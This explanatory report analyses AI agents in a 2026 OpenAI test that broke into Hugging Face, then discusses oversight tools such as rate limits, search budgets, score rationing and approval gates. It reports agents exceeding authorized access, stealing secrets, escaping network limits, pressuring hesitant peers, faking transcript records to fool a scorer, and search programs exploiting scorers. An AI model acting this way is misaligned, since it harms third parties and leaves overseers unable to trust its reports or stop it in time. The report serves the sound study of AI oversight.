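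Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped it held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better supported, because many of the agents already had a flag and believed that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly agrees with them, and adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

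Looking for gaps in the scorer before a search begins may not show what agents will do. An engineer who read OpenAI's scoring code would have found a gap, since the code accepted flags however an agent obtained them. But the agents' reason for attacking another company came from their mistaken belief about the code, not from anything in the code itself.

### Machine steps and human steps

The table lists the agents' main steps alongside what people did at the time. All times are in UTC. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so the information about what people did is based on the two companies' own accounts.

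| Date | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leave notes on the package server and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator rights on the server | An alert on 27 June leads staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overload the server, which goes down | Responders find the break-in on 5 July and rebuild the server; tests resume on 7 July |
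| 8 July | Reach the internet again at 00:06; start the main board at about 23:00 | No response recorded |
| 9–10 July | Work out the flags; find and share 14 Hugging Face logins | No response recorded |
| 11 July | Extract secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38; run commands there at 16:07 | No response recorded |
| 12 July | Gain administrator access to Hugging Face systems | No response recorded |
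| 13 July | Take their last recovered action at 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16–17 July | Continue inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July; OpenAI contacts it as a customer on 17 July |
| 19 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | An alert sounds at 12:03; staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on 20 July and says so publicly on 21 July |

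The fastest part of the attack fell on a weekend. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of these on Saturday 11 July, or about 320 an hour.

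The agents checked one another, but at their own speed. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. OpenAI quotes an exchange in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

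At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators do not know why, though they think some outside process probably ended the runs. Activity had therefore fallen substantially before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on Monday. Nothing in either company's account suggests that this earlier stop was a response to the attack, so the 58-hour figure may make the human response look more effective than it was.

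### How each company found out

Hugging Face found the break-in from a pattern in its security alerts, which it used a language model to sort through. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how much of the 58 hours went to noticing the break-in and how much to stopping it. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have added to the delay.

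Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This safeguard against misuse delayed the investigation until the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face reports that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

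OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public statement and did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July the company asked whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between that alert and the first move to stop the test. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine that ran the package server. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned task.

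On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the logins. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI told the public the next day, so almost all of the delay came before its staff understood what had happened.

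A fuller understanding took until 26 August, 46 days after the first secrets leaked, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had also faked records so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, the agents were learning to falsify records that people need to understand an incident.

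### The earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff took more than eight days to notice a problem, counting from the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets. But they had noticed related behaviour at least three times before the attack.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July incident managers still did not know how important the board was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an unusual network scan. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other systems. They understood a good part of the problem two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and they let it continue.

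OpenAI responded more strongly to the alert of 5 July. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had used and reported it to the server's maker. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board as a side effect. Less than two days after the new server came up, agents found another weakness and got back on the internet. They had a new message board later that day.

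The repair addressed a security fault but left its causes in place. OpenAI restarted a test with many impossible tasks, using agents that rarely gave up and could still share a server. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so deleting the notes could not remove what the model had learned from using them. In a search with fixed weights, by contrast, engineers can return to the starting point by clearing the archive or the transcript.

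On 19 July, leftover files caused trouble again. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator rights. Stopping the earlier agents had not been enough, because the files still worked.

### Safeguards that fired, failed or were missing

OpenAI had safeguards around its research systems, but it had left several of its strongest ones off this test.

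| Safeguard | In the incident | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | Fired | They sounded on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July; only the last led OpenAI to shut ExploitGym down |
| Limits on outside connections | Fired, then failed | They refused an agent's connection on 9 July, and it found another way out |
| Repairs to the package server | Failed | They closed one weakness, and agents found others |
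| Monitors that read agents' reasoning | Absent | They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests |
| Filters against cyber misuse | Absent | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Product instructions and automated review | Absent | OpenAI uses them for customers but did not apply them here |

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in, if the team had acted. However, OpenAI improved these monitors after the incident using what it had learned, and a monitor tuned on one attack will probably do better on that attack than on the next. An earlier alert also does not guarantee an earlier stop. On 27 June, the test continued even though staff had an alert and a largely correct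 explanation.

OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts addresses this weakness more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June uncertainty allowed the test to continue. Over the full hour, agents working at the pace of 11 July would take about 320 more actions. An hour is a great improvement on eight days, but one of those actions could still do lasting damage.

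OpenAI also had trouble stopping all of the work at once. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model and related models, but then found another copy still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. It is now developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and ways to end a test automatically when staff do not respond to an alert.

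### Delays in other cases

The Hugging Face incident is unusual in how much is known about its timing. Three other cases from 2026 have far less precise dates.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organizations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, counts three organizations and describes the tests as misconfigured. The Australian Medicare portal, a website of the country's public health insurance scheme, was reportedly accessed in June. The access came to light in August, and the Australian government heard of it in September.

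The most recent case happened at OpenAI on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by 25 September.

The table separates the delays as far as the dates allow. Disclosure runs from the violation, since the time of noticing is often unknown.

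| Case | First violation | Violation to noticing | Noticing to stopping | Violation to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | 11 July | 8 days, 7 hours | 5.5 hours to begin stopping | 10 days |
| Hugging Face attack, at Hugging Face | 11 July | Unknown | Unknown (58 hours from violation to last recovered action) | 5 days |
| Medicare portal | June | 1 to 3 months | Unknown | 2 to 4 months, to the government |
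| Anthropic's tests | April | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | 5 days at most |

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. If the count starts from the first message-board note in May, OpenAI noticed early but acted late. The ranges for Medicare and Anthropic are wide because the starting dates are known only to the month.

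Every row has some figure for disclosure, because public statements are dated, but only one has a figure for the time between noticing the incident and stopping it, which is what an overseer would most want to know. The time to disclosure doesn't show how long an incident lasted, since a company can stop one within minutes and disclose it months later. The months in the Anthropic row are therefore not evidence that agents stayed inside other organizations' systems for that long.

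These cases also cannot show how long correction usually takes, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Incidents that nobody noticed would have longer delays, and those that staff stopped within minutes may never have reached the news.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, while its largest planned training run was still on hold, and restarted that run two days later.

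Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar response. The company halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its test systems more strictly and to extend its monitoring. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. The September training run probably involved such a model, in which case it should have had a reasoning monitor. It is not known whether a monitor raised the alarm. The incident shows that OpenAI's August work had not closed every route to the internet.

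After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India links the pause to the run of 20 September, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to incidents during the summer. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI has also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

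All of these pauses began after an incident had ended or staff had stopped the run involved, so they did not shorten the delay in that incident. They gave people weeks to investigate and make repairs, which the agents' pace had not allowed during the attack. How much they help in the next incident depends on what the companies changed in the meantime.

### How far the tests speak for ordinary use

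OpenAI describes the July attack as an outlier, and the conditions were extreme. OpenAI had switched off the filters, set impossible tasks and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do. The main model was a prototype it never planned to release. In later experiments, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. When OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined.

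These figures are preliminary, and they come from a company defending its own products. They still indicate that a typical customer's agent would be very unlikely to behave as these agents did. The rate of such attacks in July is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

However, a lower rate per agent gives less protection when there are many agents. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, since the attack relied on shared work. But a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and later the first way to extract secrets, and the others could build on its discoveries as soon as it posted them.

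The human delays are a better guide to other deployments than the agents' behaviour is. Switching off a filter makes a violation more likely, but it doesn't explain why a team's observation in May failed to reach the people in charge, or why staff let the test continue in June. Those problems came from how people passed on and interpreted warnings, which can go wrong at a company with every filter switched on. OpenAI also had a security team on call, monitoring tools and outside experts. A small firm that leaves an agent working on its database overnight gets the filters built into the product, but it may have nobody awake to read an alert.

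## Rate limits and search budgets

A firm can slow its agent down overnight so that the agent does less while nobody is awake to read alerts. Software companies already use rate limits and search budgets to control costs. The two work differently for oversight, because only a search budget caps the total number of candidates tried and so changes what the search is likely to return.

### What can be limited

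An engineer has several things to count, and a cap on one leaves others free to grow.

| What the cap counts | What it holds down | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | How strongly the search selects | Work done inside each candidate |
| Tokens | The cost of running the model | The number of short candidates |
| Scorer calls | How much the search learns about the scorer | Side effects of attempts that nobody scores |
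| Actions with side effects | Harm outside the search | Exploits in the returned result |
| Parallel copies | The speed of the whole search | The total over a long session |

*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes a cap on candidates. An agent writes reward functions, the programs that score a controller while it learns a task. It may submit up to a fixed number of files per attempt, and the software drops any extras. Each file uses one sample from the session's total, and a log shows how many the agent has used. The prompt also tells the agent to reach the full total.

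### Exposure

With a search rate of *r* candidates an hour and a correction delay of *T* hours, the number tested after a violation is

exposure = *r* × *T*.

If a system tries 10,000 candidates an hour and it takes four hours for someone to stop the run, the system will have tried 40,000. Keeping that number to 100 with the same delay requires a limit of 25 candidates an hour. This makes the search 400 times slower, so trying 10,000 candidates takes nearly 17 days instead of one hour.

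The rate limit can be higher if people can stop the search sooner. If they can stop it within half an hour, a limit of 200 candidates an hour gives the same exposure of 100 candidates. With the search running at full speed, they would have to stop it within 36 seconds to keep to that exposure.

The delay is a guess, and a bad guess makes the calculation wrong. OpenAI took eight days and seven hours to notice the Hugging Face attack. With a delay that long, an engineer who chose a limit of 25 an hour on the assumption of a four-hour delay would have an exposure of about 5,000.

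Exposure measures only the number of attempts, and the harm also depends on what those attempts do. If one candidate in a thousand damages a live system, an exposure of 40,000 means about 40 damaging candidates, while an exposure of 100 means about a one-in-ten chance of any. The share of damaging candidates can also rise during an evolutionary search as an exploit spreads. If even one bad action is too many, as when an agent can delete a customer's only records, a rate limit low enough to be safe would make the agent useless.

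### The token bucket

To enforce a limit like "25 an hour", software must decide whether to allow each request. The usual method is the *token bucket*, in which tokens are permits, not the word fragments that models process.

1. The bucket holds at most *b* permits.
2. The software adds permits at a steady rate of *r* an hour and discards any that don't fit.
3. When a candidate arrives, the software checks the bucket.
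4. If it finds a permit, it removes the permit and runs the candidate.
5. If the bucket is empty, the candidate waits or the software rejects it.

Unused permits build up, so a search can run a burst after a quiet period. The most it can run in *T* hours is

*b* + *r* × *T*.

If a search receives 25 permits an hour and can store up to 100, then after four idle hours it can run 100 candidates at once and another 100 during a four-hour delay, which is twice the intended exposure. If it can store only 20, the limit has to be 20 permits an hour to keep the total at 100.

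Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this method for the company's API, which customers' programs use to send requests to its Claude models. A limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request per second, which prevents large bursts. A separate *ramp limit* caps how fast a customer's use can grow, based on the customer's recent peak plus a fixed step. A similar limit would be useful for a search, because people could look at the early candidates while few were running. But Anthropic's limit can rise every minute, which is too fast for that purpose.

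### Slower searches find the same exploits

In best-of-n sampling, the chance of returning an exploit depends on the number of draws, not their speed. Similarly, an evolutionary search compares the same programs in the same order no matter how long it waits between them. A rate limit therefore helps only if people use the extra time it gives them.

Overseers may not stop a search promptly when an exploit becomes the top-scoring candidate. In the long cache-eviction run, nobody stopped the search for at least a day after this happened.

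A budget could have helped there by ending the run at 1,100 iterations, after its best legitimate program and before the exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes how the search instead continued and discarded the legitimate program, so the researchers had to go back to it for their published result. But nobody could have known in advance that 1,100 was a safe limit, and the legitimate program had left the protected code intact only by accident.

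### What a budget costs

A search budget lowers the chance of drawing an exploit by reducing n, the number of candidates. If one sample in a thousand is an exploit, the formula for rare exploits gives a budget of 51 candidates to keep the chance of drawing at least one below 5%. The table also gives budgets for other shares of exploits, and the average value of the best honest candidate in standard deviations above an ordinary one. These averages assume that true values follow a normal distribution and that the scorer ranks honest candidates correctly.

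| Share of exploits | Largest budget | Best honest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 512 | 3.0 |

A thousand candidates without exploits would give 3.2, so a cap of 51 loses about 30% of the gain if somebody could have removed the exploits. If nobody can, the cap should be compared with an unchecked search. When an exploit counts as 0, the average true value of an unchecked search never rises above about 2.3, while the capped search averages 2.1. A small budget therefore loses little when the scorer is flawed and nobody checks its results, but it loses much more when a good check exists.

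How much a search limit reduces performance also depends on the task. Evolution clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, so Oved and colleagues advise engineers to check whether a task benefits from search before choosing a method. The same check would help in setting a budget.

Setting the budget at 51 candidates requires knowing that at most one in a thousand is an exploit. Establishing that takes reading roughly 3,000 samples, and people who have read that many could simply use the best one. The reading is worthwhile only if the rate stays the same over many later sessions, but a budget that resets each session does not limit the total risk across them. At a rate of one in a thousand, twenty sessions of 51 candidates have a 64% chance of producing at least one exploit.

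### When the score itself leaks information

A cap on scorer calls also limits how much information about the tests reaches the search. Many scorers use a fixed set of test cases and report the average score as an estimate of performance on unseen cases. This estimate is reliable for a program written without knowledge of the test cases, but it becomes less reliable once earlier scores have influenced the program.

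The theory of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how much data it takes to answer *m* questions accurately when later questions may depend on earlier answers. If an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the amount grows only with the logarithm of *m*. If the questions depend on earlier answers and the analyst receives plain averages, it can grow in proportion to *m*. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this to roughly the square root of *m*. They also described a method that can answer far more questions, but it takes too long to run on data with many attributes.

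In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how quickly plain scores can mislead. They studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard scores submissions against 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that were right more than half the time, and submits their majority vote.

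The lists have no predictive value, but each one the attacker kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these small advantages together. By a rough calculation, the vote scores about 61% and the best single list about 53%, though both would score 50% on new data. Both results use the same 1,000 scores, so most of the inflation comes from combining the lists.

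An evolutionary search also combines programs, and it can carry over features that scored well by chance along with those that improve performance. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search that rewrote the software around a coding agent and reached a perfect score on 30 security tasks, where the original software scored 46.7 out of 100. The search selected which versions to keep using the same tasks it was trying to improve on. The paper also describes agent software that assumed every task contained one particular kind of memory error. The paper's own runs did not show such hard-coding, which the researchers credit to a step that finds task-specific rules and replaces them with general ones.

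### Rationing the score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new error rate only when a submission beats the lowest rate so far by more than a fixed margin, and it rounds the new rate to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old rate. With a margin of 0.01, the published rate can improve only about 100 times, whether the team submits 1,000 entries or a million.

With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the Ladder's published best differs from the true best by at most about

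(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

leaving out constants, with high probability. Under Kaggle's practice of publishing nearly exact scores, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). The theorem places no limit on how many entries a team submits or how it chooses them. It does assume that the test cases are independent draws from the population where people will use the winner. It covers the leading score only, and a separate Ladder for each team works only if no team has several accounts.

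In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, Kaggle's scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. The contestants had barely overfitted, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, but not that this contest needed it.

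*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that limits how many times the software can detect overfitting before it stops answering. The search can read the training set freely, but not the holdout set. For each candidate, the software compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training score. This reveals only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns a noisy version of the holdout score and subtracts one from the budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

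Until the budget runs out, there is a high probability that all of Thresholdout's answers are within a chosen distance of the true average. This holds if scores are between 0 and 1, test cases are independent, and the search sees the holdout set only through Thresholdout. A search that rarely overfits uses little of the budget, and the number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout set.

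With the theorem's constants, however, the proven guarantee requires about 17 million test cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfits. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, and smaller sets may work in practice. But the database scheduler's test program had only three workloads, so no theorem of this kind gives a useful guarantee for it.

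These methods also address only one way a score can be wrong. They keep the score on the test cases close to the score the same scorer would give on fresh cases. A scheduler that skips 99 transactions in 100 scores well on any workload, so its score is accurate in this sense. The Ladder would publish that score at once because the jump is so large, but it would hide the small, legitimate gains that an evolutionary search needs to choose parents. Rationing helps more when an agent has to discover an exploit by probing the scorer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it used intermediate submissions to extract information about METR's hidden tests.

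### What current products cap

Commercial products have rate limits and budgets, mostly to control costs and manage capacity. Anthropic's standard API limits come in three tiers, and the table gives the lowest and highest for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. The totals for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, come from *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a third-party guide.

| Product | Limit on speed | Limit on the total |
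|---|---|---|
| Claude API, Start tier | 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute | $500 a month |
| Claude API, Scale tier | 13,000 requests and 2 million output tokens a minute | $200,000 a month |
| Claude Code workflows | 16 agents at once | 1,000 agents per run |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | One agent job at a time per AI engine | Caps on outputs and running time |

An independent scheduler sample uses about 5,000 tokens. Even if all of these were output tokens, the Start tier would allow 4,800 candidates an hour and the Scale tier 24,000. Over a four-hour delay, the Start tier would allow at least 19,200 candidates, unless the $500 ran out first. These limits protect Anthropic's servers and contain its customers' bills, but they are far too high to give a person time to react.

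A Claude Code workflow is a script that starts many agents on one job. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session". When a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is expected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, the user sees a warning, but the run continues. The ultracode setting, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns this warning off. Users can also choose a size for their workflows, which Anthropic passes to the model as advice rather than a cap.

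A workflow that reaches the user's subscription limit can pause and restart by itself shortly after the limit resets. This is convenient, but it means the work can resume without anyone checking it.

Mintlify's *cli startup flags* lists optional caps on turns and spending for Claude Code, which work only in non-interactive runs. In a test on the blog *when the docs fall short investigating claude codes budget cap*, a run with a $0.01 cap stopped after it had already cost $0.08. The software probably checked the cost against the cap only after the model had finished its response. An overshoot of seven cents is trivial, but software that caps actions has to check the cap before each one.

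GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a system that comes closer to limiting side effects. Its agents have read-only access and can make changes, such as posting a comment, only through a separate, capped channel. Comments posted this way cannot set off further workflows, so two agents cannot keep triggering each other. The system also includes built-in delays and manual reviews.

### How limits fail

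A per-agent rate limit does little when there are many agents. On 11 July, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged fewer than one recorded action per agent every two hours. Even a limit of one action per agent per hour would have allowed more than twice as many actions as were recorded. Only a limit on the whole test could have slowed the attack much.

Score rationing has the same weakness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one competitor holds *M* accounts, the Ladder needs about *M* times as much test data to stay equally accurate. With a fixed amount of data, the possible error grows with the cube root of *M*, so 1,000 agents that share their scores could make that error ten times as large.

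A limit can also apply to the wrong resource. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, limited each agent's time but not its calls to the scorer, so a faster agent could learn more in the same time. A cap on calls might not have helped either, because the agents could read the file containing the answers and were only instructed not to use it directly.

Token limits have a similar gap. Anthropic's input limit does not count most text cached from an earlier request. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. Agents and evolutionary searches resend much of the same text, so they benefit more than most users.

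Developers can also move work to a service or model with a different limit. Anthropic's batch service has its own limits and no ramp limit, and a single batch can contain 100,000 requests. Anthropic's older and newer models often have separate limits too, so a search that uses several models can run faster than any one model's limit allows. A developer with enough hardware can avoid all of these caps by running a model with public weights.

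Companies also have commercial reasons to raise limits. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* reported a monthly spending cap of $5,000 for Tier 4 customers in December 2025. Today's Scale tier has a cap of $200,000. The lowest tier once allowed 50 requests a minute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *claude api rate limits enterprise*, while today's Start tier allows 1,000 for Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons are inexact because Anthropic has reorganized its tiers and starts some new customers on lower limits, but both increases are large. When Anthropic stopped counting cached input toward limits for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it presented the change as a way for customers to do more within their existing limits.

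Raising a rate limit makes sense when its purpose is to share computing capacity, since capacity grows. That growth is no reason to raise a limit meant for oversight, because people do not read alerts any faster. Customers can set lower limits of their own, but they can also raise or remove those limits to restore access sooner, and at a small firm the engineer waiting for the result may be able to do so.

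## Approval gates

An approval gate stops the system until a person answers, whereas a rate limit gives people time to look at a search but doesn't require them to. If the reviewer spots a violation, it never happens, so there is no correction delay. If the reviewer misses it, the delay begins as usual, and colleagues may be slower to suspect something that somebody has approved.

### Four places for a gate

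The engineer with the database scheduler could put a gate at any of four points.

| Gate | What the reviewer sees | What has already happened | Reviews for 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | One command or file change | The effects of earlier actions | 10,000 or more |
| Before every candidate runs | A complete program with no score | The effects of earlier candidates | 10,000 |
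| At every new best candidate | A program, its score and the previous best | The test runs of this candidate and all earlier ones | About 10 if candidates are independent |
| Before the final result goes into use, or before an irreversible step | The winner and its score, or the step itself | The whole search, or everything up to that step | 1, plus one for each irreversible step |

Coding agents usually have the first kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

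A reviewer who sees one action at a time can also approve several individually harmless steps that add up to something forbidden. In the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approve or deny an agent's actions on one of four screens. These range from one that omits the action's details and the agent's history to one that links the request to earlier actions and their combined consequence.

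If a reviewer must approve every candidate before it runs, they can read the whole program before it can do any harm, but they have to predict what it will do. This suits a search with a few candidates that each take a lot of compute to run. If the search runs in a sealed environment, approving only the final result is enough. If it runs on a live database, the reviewer has to approve each irreversible step, such as deleting records, before it happens.

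The engineer then has to list the irreversible steps in advance, and the type of action is only a rough guide to which steps those are. Deleting a file, for example, can be undone only if there is a backup. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered consequences and reversibility as well as the type of action, and the paper suggests that permission prompts should show whether a change can be undone.

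In some products, the user approves a plan instead of each step. This works for an agent with a well-defined job, but a plan for a search can't describe candidates that the model hasn't written yet.

### What one reviewer can handle

If a review takes two minutes on average, one person would need about 333 hours to review 10,000 candidates, which is more than eight 40-hour weeks. A search that tries 10,000 candidates an hour would need about 333 people reviewing at the same time to run at full speed.

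Even when a reviewer can keep up on average, requests have to wait, because they arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. If *q* requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear *c*, the average wait in hours is

wait = *q* / (*c* × (*c* − *q*)).

This formula assumes that a single reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The table gives the waits for *c* = 30.

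| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 29.5 | 98% | About 2 hours |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows as long as requests keep coming |

If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply near the limit.

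The formula applies to agents that keep sending requests no matter how many are already waiting. An agent that stops at a gate to wait for approval can't overload the reviewer, but it can only work at the reviewer's pace. If 100 such agents share one reviewer, each gets an answer about once every three hours and 20 minutes.

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading less of each request. At 29.5 requests an hour, cutting the average review from two minutes to one reduces the wait from about two hours to about one minute. Adding a second reviewer would shorten the wait about as much but would require another salary, whereas hurrying adds no expense until a reviewer approves a request that should have been rejected.

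### Why the winner is hard to check

A gate on the final result needs only one review, so the reviewer could spend an hour on it. But the search picked that result for its high score, which is weak evidence of whether it is honest.

Reading some of the other candidates hardly helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 draws and a one-in-a-thousand exploit, the winner has a 63% chance of being an exploit. If the reviewer reads 100 candidates at random and finds nothing wrong, that chance falls only to 59%, because an exploit could still be among the other 900.

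*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes exploits that ranked above genuine programs. On Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers, the best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. One exploit searched the functions running at the time for names such as "sim" and "eval", then tried to use what it found to score several plans itself and submit the best.

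The researchers noticed the exploits by reading programs and then discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This was a practical way to clean up a finished batch, but as a permanent rule it would discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit with a modest score.

What helps a reviewer most is evidence that the scorer did not use, such as the scheduler's count of completed transactions.

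### Reviewing only new leaders

It is much cheaper to review a candidate only when it scores higher than all the earlier ones. Suppose the candidates are independent and no two have the same score. The first is always a leader, and the second beats it half the time. The best of the first *k* candidates is equally likely to be in any of the *k* positions, so the *k*th candidate is a new leader with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of leaders among *n* candidates is therefore

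1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58.

For 10,000 candidates, this gives an average of 9.8 leaders. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) explains that the result is the same for every continuous distribution of scores. Even a scorer with heavy-tailed errors therefore produces no more leaders. The standard deviation is about 2.9, so most sessions of this size would have between 4 and 16.

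At two minutes each, reviewing the ten candidates that beat every earlier one takes 20 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 333 hours. On average, about five of these leaders appear among the first 100 candidates and fewer than one among the last 5,000. A search that tries 10,000 candidates an hour gets through its first 100 in 36 seconds, so it would have to pause for review often at the start and rarely after that.

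Exploits increase the number of reviews. Suppose ten of the 10,000 candidates are exploits that outscore every honest one. If the reviewer rejects each exploit, the best honest candidate so far remains the one to beat, so all ten need review and the total is about 20. In a sealed test with independent candidates, the reviewer can instead wait until the end and go down the final ranking to the first honest candidate. That takes only 11 reviews here, provided the software has kept the runners-up.

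Reviewing leaders during the run is more useful in an evolutionary search, where it can prevent an exploit from becoming a parent. When Oved and colleagues reran only the would-be leaders, they needed about six checks per 200-round run, close to the formula's 5.9. The match may be partly luck, since evolved programs are not independent.

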